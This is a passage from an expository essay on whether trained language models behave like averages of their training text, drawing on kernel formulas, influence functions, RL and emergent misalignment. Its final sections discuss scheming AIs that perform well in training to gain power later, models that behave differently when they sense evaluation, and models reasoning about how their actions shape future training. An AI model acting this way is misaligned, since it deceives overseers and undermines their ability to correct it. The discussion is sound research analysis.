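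His proof follows training step by step. In a short time dt, training example i changes the output on a query x by −L′_i·K_t(x, x_i)·dt. Here L′_i is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on that example, and K_t is the tangent kernel at the current weights. Adding up all the examples and all the moments of training gives

f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ₀) − Σ ∫ L′_i·K_t(x, x_i) dt

where the sum runs over the training examples and θ_T are the weights at the end. The formula is exact for gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend it to SGD and Adam for the network's expected output, with an error proportional to the step size. Their proof assumes smooth activations, which excludes ReLU.

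The formula is correct, but a weighted sum is an average only if the weights are positive and add up to 1. For example, training the predictor f(x) = w·x from w = 0 on a single example with input 1 and target 1 ends at w = 1. The predictor then outputs 3 on the input 3 and −2 on the input −2. Both outputs are sums over the one training example, as in Domingos's theorem, but the average of that example's target is 1 for every input. If the true rule is y = x, the predictor is also exactly right far from its training data. The formula holds just as well for a network that extrapolates perfectly, although Domingos suggests that the theorem helps explain why networks often fail far from their training data.

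In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) found in experiments that their networks extrapolated perfectly on simple tasks. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on shapes that differed too much from those in training.

Calling the network a kernel machine is also debatable. In an ordinary kernel machine, each example's coefficient is the same for every query. Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients in his formula depend on the query, and Courtois and colleagues find this dependence hard to interpret. They point out that only the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine.

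Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, partly solve this problem by writing the trained network exactly as a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. Their result holds for steps of ordinary size, provided that the untrained network gives the same output for every input. If the network's outputs are log-probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, the slope of the loss is the same throughout training, so the sum reduces to a single kernel machine with fixed coefficients.

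Language models use the same kind of output and loss. If we apply the result of Bell and colleagues to them, a token's log-probability is its starting value plus a contribution from every training example. Adding log-probabilities multiplies probabilities, so two contributions of log 2 make a token four times as likely, which would not happen in an average of texts. A contribution is negative when its example makes the token less likely.

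Domingos's formula does not support his broader conclusion that gradient descent only selects from features the architecture fixes in advance and does not discover new representations of the data. The kernel depends on the weights, which change during training, and it stays fixed only in lazy training. In the difference-of-squares model with a starting size of 0.01, the kernel at first gives both inputs equal importance. By the end of training, it gives the second input about 12 times as much importance as the first. Training on a single example has therefore made two queries that differ only in the first input much more alike for the network.

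For a network that learns features, finding the kernel requires first training the network and recording its weights along the way. The formula can then show how much each example contributed to an answer. But it does not predict which contexts a language model will come to treat as similar, and the model's answers to new text depend on those similarities.

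## Do trained language models behave like averages of text?

Word counts reproduce much of what small language models predict, but less of what larger ones do. Word counts also do not explain how models solve tasks missing from their training data. Chatbots often give strikingly similar answers, but this is at least partly due to steps developers take after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

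### How far word counts go

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and compared its predictions with those of rules based on counts. Each rule takes up to seven preceding tokens and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. It then predicts the next token from what followed every match in the training stories. For example, in a story about someone called Roxy who "loved to climb", one rule matched a full stop, any token and then "loved to". Both this rule and the transformer predicted "play" as the next word.

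For each token in 100 new stories, Nguyen picked the one of these 378 rules whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, then checked whether both gave the same token the highest probability.

| Rules available | Same top choice as the transformer |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule: use the longest recent match | 56.7% |
| Best rule that keeps only the most recent tokens | 65.6% |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 71.1% |
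| Best rule that may also use wildcards | 78.0% |

On Wikipedia text, the best rules matched 68% of the transformer's top choices. The higher figures overstate how much counting explains, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's answer. With hundreds of rules to choose from, one may match even if the transformer does something quite different. The fixed rule was not chosen this way, so its 56.7% is the fairer figure. Nguyen calls the rules a description rather than an explanation, because they don't predict which rule will match next.

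For larger models, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* tried to predict the log-probability of each word from three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how close its meaning is to the context. The share of variance these explained peaked early in training, at 86% to 98% depending on the model. It then fell, most for the largest Pythia models, but stayed above half even with 12 billion weights.

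Half of the variance is less impressive than it sounds, because any good predictor of English has to agree with the counts to some extent. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models with people, using a dataset in which at least 100 people had completed each of 3,085 sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a ...". They also ranked the possible next words by five-word counts from Wikipedia. This ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the human answers and 0.48 with a Pythia model's predictions, so the model followed the counts more closely than people did. Across Pythia models, the correlation with the counts fell with size, from 0.57 for 70 million weights to 0.44 for 2.8 billion, while the match with human answers generally improved.

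Counts also contain information that networks miss. When Llama-2 70B, a network with 70 billion weights, gave the true next token a very low probability, the longest-match lookup of Liu and colleagues predicted that token correctly more than 20% of the time. Combining the lookup's predictions with the network's gave much better predictions than the network alone. A network that already worked mainly by looking up long matches would have gained little.

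### Which documents influence an answer

Counts show whether a prediction resembles the training text, but not which documents caused it. Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if training had left out a given document. For a document z and an answer z′, the estimate is based on

∇L(z′) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of curvatures of the training loss. Without H⁻¹, this is just the dot product of two gradients, much like the tangent kernel in Domingos's formula.

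For example, suppose a model has one weight, c, which it always outputs, and training minimises half the mean squared error on the targets 0, 0, 0 and 8. Training ends at c = 2. Leaving out the 8 would move c to 0. The gradient for the 8 is 2 − 8 = −6, the curvature H is 1 and there are four examples, so the method predicts a change of −6/4, which would move c to 0.5. The predicted change has the right direction and roughly the right size. For a large language model, computing H exactly is impractical, so researchers approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which it normally hasn't.

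Roger Grosse and co-authors first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using models with up to about 50 billion weights. They found that larger models relied on texts with a more abstract connection to the answer than smaller models did.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the method to compare how models answer factual and reasoning questions. The study ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. The table shows how often the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents.

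| Model size | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The factual questions for the larger model were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure. The documents did contain answers to reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in a random subset of documents, but these documents ranked outside the top 500.

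The documents that influenced answers to reasoning questions often showed a method. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others in the same way, even though the questions used different numbers. This mostly did not happen with control questions that looked similar but required no calculation. Some of the effect seemed to come from how the documents laid out their steps.

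These results suggest that the models learned a general method from many worked examples. But five million documents are only a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and I see no good reason to disagree.

The larger uncertainty is about influence functions themselves. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that a document can score highly because it shares an incidental feature with the question. To test this, they trained pairs of GPT-2 models, one on all the text and the other on text without a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They checked whether influence functions picked out the sentences that only the first model had seen. The highly ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain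 the pattern or fact.

The documents that state a fact can also differ from those a model learns it from. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study in which keyword search was better than influence functions at finding texts that state a fact. *DATE-LM* (2025) corrupted the facts consistently so that shared words no longer identified the source, and influence-type methods then beat keyword search. Removing the documents that influence-type methods identified and retraining the model also changed its factual answers the most.

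Experiments that remove text before training provide more direct evidence of generalisation. In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed every phrase of the form "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. Models trained on the remaining text still partly learned the pattern from related constructions, which they could not have done by counting occurrences of the phrase.

### A mixture of tasks or a general method

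Nobody knows the exact target distribution for ordinary text, but it is known for a regression problem that Allan Raventós and co-authors created in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each prompt is a list of pairs x and y, where y = w·x plus noise and the vector w stays the same throughout the prompt. A transformer has to predict y for the next x. In each training prompt, w is one of M fixed vectors w₁, …, w_M, called tasks.

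The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for these training data really is an average. It uses the vector

w = Σ wᵢ·exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the pairs in the prompt so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This works like the mixture of writers, with tasks in place of writers.

For example, suppose x is a single number, the noise variance is 1 and there are two training tasks, with slopes 1 and 3. A prompt contains the pairs (1, 2.5) and (2, 5), which lie on a line of slope 2.5. The total squared errors are 11.25 for slope 1 and 1.25 for slope 3, so slope 3 gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight. The mixture therefore predicts with a slope of 2.99. Fitting a line to the two points gives a slope of 2.5, which is right if the prompt comes from a new task, but line fitting is less accurate on average than the mixture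 for prompts from the training tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the mixture and could not solve new tasks. With many more, it solved new tasks and stopped behaving like the mixture, although the mixture would have had a lower loss on the training distribution. For a smaller transformer, this change happened at about 2,900 tasks. Above that number, its learning curves looked like those of a transformer trained on an unlimited supply of tasks.

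In 2025, Daniel Wurgaft and co-authors proposed an explanation that describes the transformer's behaviour as a blend of two methods, one that memorises the training tasks and one that works for the whole family of tasks. Memorising gives a better fit, but it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, while the general method does not. A preference for simplicity can therefore outweigh the better fit when there are many tasks. The blend is an average of two methods rather than of training examples.

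The experiment shows that training does not always find the averaging solution when it is optimal. It is weaker evidence about how far language models can generalise, because the new tasks were still linear functions with different coefficients.

Counting can also be a general method if the counts come from the prompt. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gave transformers strings from artificial languages. The predictions of large transformers were closer to those of a model that counts three-token sequences in the prompt (an average distance of 0.21) than to the true probabilities of the language (0.36), on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The transformers were using simple statistics of the prompt rather than of their training data.

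### Similar answers from different models

The best-known evidence that language models produce uniform text comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description. To measure how similar two answers were, they turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8.

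Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both described phone cases with phrases like "sleek, without compromising". When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are very low because those answers share no topic. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. But pairs in the original study passed this threshold two to three times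 as often, so a shared topic does not explain all of the similarity.

They also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest used many other images, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, but much of this variety came from answers that gave several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1% compared time to a river. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

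Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. If 80% of people also chose a river, the models would be reproducing human habits accurately. The true share is probably lower, but without a measurement one cannot tell how much variety the models have lost. In either case, repeatedly choosing the most popular metaphor is different from averaging metaphors.

Using language models can also make human writing more uniform. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from a language model, but these stories were also more similar to one another.

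The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains the sameness differently. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), he describes generative AI as a system that retrieves and combines information using formulas. He argues that much of human culture is formulaic too and that formulas are how traditions get passed on, so he calls generative AI "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". He cites classic studies of folktales and of oral poets, who composed long poems from stock phrases.

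This account fits the evidence better than averaging does. Nguyen's rules with wildcards resemble formulas with blanks to fill in, and the method for calculating a slope is a formula in the ordinary sense. But it is harder to test, because almost any skill can count as a formula if the formula is abstract enough. The account also sets no clear limit on what a model could produce by combining the formulas it has learned.

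### Pretraining, preference tuning and temperature

Low temperature, which can make text more repetitive, cannot explain the results of Jiang and colleagues, because they mostly used a temperature of 1. However, they also used top-p sampling, which left out the least probable tokens, those making up the last 10% of the probability. When they raised the temperature to 2 and filtered out improbable tokens by another method, 61.2% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

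The effect of decoding (how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities) is easier to see when the model stays the same. Liu and colleagues had Llama-2 70B continue real documents and measured the length of the passages in its output that also occurred in a large corpus. These matches were longer than in human writing when the program always picked the most probable token, but close to the human lengths with top-p sampling. So a pretrained model can write text that resembles human text in this respect, and always choosing the top token moves its text closer to stock phrases.

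Preference tuning changes the probabilities themselves. Developers typically collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the language model to get high rewards without moving too far from the pretrained model. If π₀(y) is the pretrained model's probability for an answer y, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away, the ideal result is

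π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose a pretrained model compares time to a river in 40% of its answers, to a thief in 30% and to a loom in 30%. If the reward for the river comparison is half a point higher than for the others and β is 0.25, training multiplies its probability by e², or about 7.4, and rescaling then brings it to 83%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 instead would raise it only to 47%. A slight preference shared by most raters can therefore remove most of the variety in the answers.

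The formula also shows how preference tuning can act like low temperature. If raters tend to like familiar text, part of the reward rises with log π₀(y). When that part equals β·log π₀(y), the formula squares the original probabilities, exactly as a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole answers would.

In 2023, Robert Kirk and co-authors found that training on human preferences made answers considerably less varied than fine-tuning on example answers did, although it generalised better to new kinds of input. Pretraining alone seems to have a different effect. In Jacobs and Grobol's data, the pretrained Pythia model gave a probability of only about 25% to words that three-quarters of people chose, so its predictions were more spread out than human answers. Part of the reason may be that ordinary text can continue in ways that people don't consider when filling in a blank, such as "a new hive"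 where people would write "hive".

Pretraining still matters because it determines which answers are common to begin with, and companies train on overlapping data. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that models may have learned from text written by other models. Comparing finished chatbots with one another cannot separate these causes. The evidence still suggests that the most uniform behaviour is a poor guide to what a pretrained model has learned.

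Some of the lost variety is also easy to recover. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompt changes reliably made answers more diverse, so tuned models can still produce the less common ideas.

### When the target is a reward

For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, developers also train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The goal is then a high success rate rather than a match with human text, so a solution that no person would have written counts as much as a familiar one.

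Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Yang Yue and co-authors argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that the pretrained model could already produce the successful lines of reasoning. They compared six training methods and found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

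The argument depends on how many attempts a model gets. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. After training, it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 50%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained model would almost certainly solve all of them, while the trained model would still solve only half.

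However, success after many attempts can be misleading. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing finds the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. To show that a model could already solve a problem, one has to check its reasoning as well as its answer.

The formula for preference tuning helps to locate the disagreement. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the ideal result multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. This is pure sharpening, because the relative probabilities of the correct answers don't change. But if β is 0.1, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises a success rate of 1% to 99.6%. Turning a solution that appears once in a million attempts into the usual answer is also sharpening, but for anyone using the model it amounts to a new ability.

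Actual training also differs from the formula because it can learn only from the attempts it samples. If a correct solution has a probability of one in a billion, a few thousand attempts will almost certainly miss it. However, training on easier problems changes weights that the model also uses for harder ones, which can make correct solutions to the harder problems common enough to find. Ordering problems so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones is called a curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position to Yue and co-authors.

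Mingjie Liu and co-authors reported in 2025 that, after longer training on a wider range of tasks, a model solved some problems on which the starting model had failed in every attempt. A finite number of failures cannot prove that the starting model had no chance of solving them. But if it would need millions of attempts to sample a solution, saying that it could already produce one explains very little. Yue and co-authors' result is best read as a finding about the training methods they tested, not as a general limit on reinforcement learning.

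### A faster algorithm for 3SUM

In 2026, an AI system refuted a well-known conjecture in computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A textbook algorithm takes about n² steps, and decades of work had reduced that number only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Researchers conjectured that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2, and they used this conjecture, called the 3SUM hypothesis, to argue that many other problems were hard.

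Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, give an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Ignoring constant factors, this saves less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers, but any exponent below 2 refutes the hypothesis. The same method refutes a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, by lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

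The algorithm works in three main steps:

1. Known methods turn 3SUM into many questions about whether two small sets have a member in common.
2. A matrix product can answer these questions. If a row of one matrix marks the members of one set and a column of another matrix marks the members of a second set, the corresponding entry of the product counts the members they share.
3. Only a small fraction of the entries are needed. The new algorithm takes a fast multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity by Arnold Schönhage, and leaves out operations that contribute only to unwanted entries.

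Multiplying an N×D matrix by a D×N matrix gives a product with N² entries. Calculating up to N²/√D wanted entries one at a time takes about N²·√D operations. When D is small enough compared with N, the new method takes about N²/D^0.063 operations, which is less than one per entry of the full product.

Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on the hardness of a related problem. The model instead developed an algorithm for that problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm, and Claude verified the main results in the proof checker Lean. A second paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed within the month.

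This result is hard to describe as an average of the existing literature, which contained slower algorithms and a widely used conjecture that nothing much faster existed. It was not the obvious next step either, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

The result is compatible with Shalizi's account, since Coppersmith's method, Schönhage's identity and most of the reductions had been in print for years. But the difficult step was finding a combination that worked. Human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known parts.

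The discovery shows what a language model can produce but not its typical output, since people hear about the successful sessions. A model that can refute a conjecture may still give a cliché, such as comparing time to a river, when someone asks for a metaphor. A single case also cannot show how much of the ability came from pretraining on text and how much from later training.

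## What follows for the goals that training gives an AI system?

An AI system can behave well in training for different reasons, and those reasons can lead to very different behaviour later. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and co-authors trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Going for the coin and going right earned the same reward. The network learned to go right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else.

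A network's "goal" here is shorthand for what its behaviour tends to bring about across many situations, including some not in the training data. Two different goals can therefore lead to the same behaviour on all the training data and different behaviour elsewhere, just as two different curves can pass through the same points.

Safety researchers worry most about a model that behaves well in training only as a means to another goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls a model a schemer if it understands how it is being trained and performs well to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer would also behave well on tests of its goals, so passing such tests is weak evidence that a model isn't one.

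### The counting argument

The main theoretical argument for expecting schemers compares numbers of goals:

1. Performing well in training may be a good way for a model to gain power later.
2. If it is, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to perform well in training, because power helps with almost any goal.
3. Goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific, since they have to fit what training rewards.
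4. Most of the goals that fit the training are therefore schemers' goals.
5. So, without a strong reason to expect otherwise, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith trusts a "hazy" version of the argument more, which replaces the last two steps with a weaker claim. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless something in training works against it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human-level, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has gone through standard training.

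He also doubts the first premise. Training might keep changing a model's goals even while the model performs well, in which case scheming would not protect those goals. The power might also come too late, or be too unlikely, to make scheming worthwhile.

### The same argument predicts overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so by that reasoning training should find one that overfits.

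In one example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from problems to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of them get all the training problems right, and almost all of these are wrong on nearly every other problem. But the trained network generalised to new problems.

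Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we know of no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides the outcomes. Dividing the future into "the model schemes" and "it does not" gives scheming a probability of 50%, while a finer division can give almost any number. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

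The objection works against an argument that counts every function equally. A network with random weights is far more likely to compute some functions than others, as the work on the parameter-function map showed, and gradient descent adds further biases. But in replies to the essay, Evan Hubinger and others argue that functions should be weighted by how strongly training favours them, and that the counting argument still holds when they are.

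Suppose a network's weights are stored in a 1,000-bit file. If a lookup table takes up 900 bits, the other 100 can have any values, so 2^100 files contain the table. If a general rule needs only 100 bits, 2^900 files contain it. Counting files instead of functions therefore correctly predicts that the network generalises.

The same method applies to goals. Suppose that each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability, that the intended goal takes 30 bits to describe, and that a million other goals, all leading to scheming, take 40 bits each. Each of the others is about a thousand times less likely than the intended goal, but together they are about a thousand times more likely. If scheming also requires 20 bits of extra machinery, the intended goal is about a thousand times more likely than all the others combined. The weighted argument is valid in form, but it can support either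 conclusion depending on these numbers, which nobody has measured for a real model.

The comparison with overfitting is also limited because ordinary generalisation concerns new examples from the same source as the training data. A function that often gets such examples wrong is unlikely to fit many of them in training. But a schemer that always behaves well in training fits all the training examples. The success of neural networks on held-out data is therefore no evidence about goals that produce different behaviour only outside training.

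The coin game is a better guide because the two goals did differ outside training. One commenter on the essay points out that placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, and the network learned none of them. This favours Belrose and Pope's view that networks don't pick at random from all the rules that fit. But the fix worked because someone knew which situation to add. Developers can't easily do the same for a schemer, because it would behave well in any situation it recognised as training.

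### Does training pick from a list of goals?

Belrose and Pope also question whether a network contains a goal as a separate part that training could replace without changing anything else. They think such a design would be wasteful, because the network would have to keep information that is useful only for goals it doesn't have. In their view, a trained network has many habits that depend on context, and a "goal" is a summary that people attach to them afterwards.

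This weakens any argument that treats goals as items to count. It doesn't rule out scheming, since a collection of habits could include planning ahead and concealing the plan. A network could pursue an aim fairly consistently through many habits, without storing the aim in one place, just as many narrow rules were enough for legal play in Othello.

### Simplicity and speed

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) admits that researchers do not understand the inductive biases of machine learning well. He therefore considers two cases, one in which the result depends heavily on the path training takes and one in which it hardly does. According to *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary by another author, he argues that training favours deceptive models in both cases and, in particular, that they are simpler than models with the intended goal, although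 slower.

Here, a model is simpler if the code that would specify it is shorter. A schemer can have almost any goal, so training can give it a very simple one. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is small because schemers and non-schemers alike need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. A schemer needs less code only for the part of the network that turns one of these concepts into a goal.

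The evidence on simplicity bias doesn't settle the matter. Training tends to find simple functions by several measures, but the measures rank functions differently, and none of the experiments compared descriptions of goals. Belrose and Pope instead appeal to the bias toward low-frequency functions. They argue that this bias works against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested.

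That argument depends on how the network represents its inputs. A function can change rapidly across raw inputs and still be a smooth function of the network's internal features. If a network already has a feature for "this looks like a test", it can behave differently in tests without a sharp change in how its output depends on its features. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

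Speed may matter more than simplicity. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its long-term goal and look out for chances to act on that goal, which takes reasoning that the task does not require. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, and that developers could increase it by putting models under time pressure. Hubinger's summariser replies that models restricted to little computation would not be competitive. That objection applies to a very strong restriction, but a milder one could be enough, because a small difference in reward can decide which behaviour survives.

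To apply the formula for the ideal result of preference tuning, suppose 1% of a model's attempts contain scheming in their written reasoning and the penalty strength β is 0.1.

| Average reward of the scheming attempts, compared with the others | Share after training |
|---|---|
| 0.2 lower | 0.14% |
| the same | 1% |
| 0.5 higher | 60% |

If scheming makes no difference to reward, its share stays at the level pretraining set, however many possible goals would lead to it. If the extra reasoning wastes effort, training reduces the share. If thinking about how the grader works helps a model find loopholes, training can make such thinking common. The formula doesn't cover a motive that leaves no trace in the text, and real training only approximates the formula. Even so, it suggests asking which behaviour earns more reward before counting possible goals.

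Experiments can also test Hubinger's distinction between the two kinds of training. The copies of BERT agreed on the standard test but not on swapped sentences, which shows that small differences between training runs can determine how a model behaves on unusual inputs. If goals are equally sensitive to the path training takes, we can't predict which goal it will select with a single calculation.

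### Training on insecure code

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of behaviour can also change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time.

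In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the same kind of code did not make the model broadly misaligned. The misaligned model therefore seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would give such code without being asked, and not only how to write it.

Later work made the effect easier to study. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) introduced other harmful datasets, and 99% of the resulting models' answers were coherent, compared with 67% before. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. Training a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it. Such an adapter adds to one of the network's weight matrices a matrix that is the product of one column and one row. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

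Counting every function equally would not have predicted this result either, because most functions that reproduce the 6,000 pieces of code would produce nonsense on all other inputs, not coherent harmful advice. But experts surveyed before publication had not expected the result, so no one had a better theory of inductive bias that predicted it.

### Why the general solution wins

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and leave everything else unchanged. A linear example shows why gradient descent might not find this solution. Suppose a weight g changes behaviour on all prompts and a weight c changes it only on code. If the pretrained model responds three times as strongly to g as to c, the amount of harmful behaviour is

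on code: 3g + c  on other prompts: 3g

Training on code alone requires 3g + c = 1. Gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches g = 0.3 and c = 0.1, so harmful behaviour on other prompts rises to 0.9. The narrow solution, g = 0 and c = 1, fits just as well, but its squared distance from the start is ten times as large. Adding examples of normal behaviour on other prompts would leave the narrow solution as the only one that fits.

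Real models seem to behave similarly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and co-authors that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues then tried to find a narrower solution without adding data. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the step size rose and fell during training. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on general questions at the same or a lower training loss. In most of their experiments, broad misalignment increased as the model fitted the narrow data better.

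This test covered only one model and one dataset, so other changes to training might still work. But in this case, as with the choice between optimisers for ordinary text, the data seem to matter more than the details of the training steps.

The pretrained model also influences where the misalignment appears. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the pretrained and fine-tuned models' scores on general and harmful questions. The models' internal representations of a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. This resembles the experiment with cities, where representations formed in pretraining determined how fine-tuning generalised.

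One popular explanation is that the model takes on a different persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes work that measured how a model's internal activity changes when it is instructed to be evil or kind. Narrow fine-tuning shifted that activity along the same directions. The persona explanation fits the control experiment with the security class, but Zhang and colleagues caution that it may describe a correlation rather than a mechanism.

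Fine-tuning may also cause misalignment by making a model forget some of its earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused more broad misalignment than those with the most upvotes, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Good chemistry answers don't teach a model to be harmful, so forgetting may explain part of the effect.

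### Doubts about the size of the effect

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced broad misalignment from narrow training but found the effect more brittle than earlier work suggested. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

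The measured rates are uncertain too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a study in which using a different judge or threshold to score the same answers changed the rate substantially. The paper proposes measuring eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and comparing each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same type, which would help separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

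None of these rates estimates the probability of scheming. The training data in these experiments contain bad behaviour, but the argument about scheming is about models that behave well throughout training. The fine-tuned models also give harmful answers openly, whereas a schemer would hide its intentions. The experiments do show that training on a narrow set of examples can produce a broad change in behaviour. That could help safety as well as harm it, since good behaviour might spread in the same way.

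### A model that reasons about its own training

In October 2026, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for scheming, reported more direct evidence about one ability that scheming requires. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts of standard tests in which the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. The model wrote, for example, that a misaligned action could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning.

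A model scheming to protect its goals from training would have to reason like this. Højmark and Newman's observation therefore weakens one reason for dismissing scheming, which is that the reasoning it requires is too elaborate for training to produce. Belrose and Pope had argued that such reasoning would be hard to implement in networks that behave like collections of shallow ones. A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, as it can for parity.

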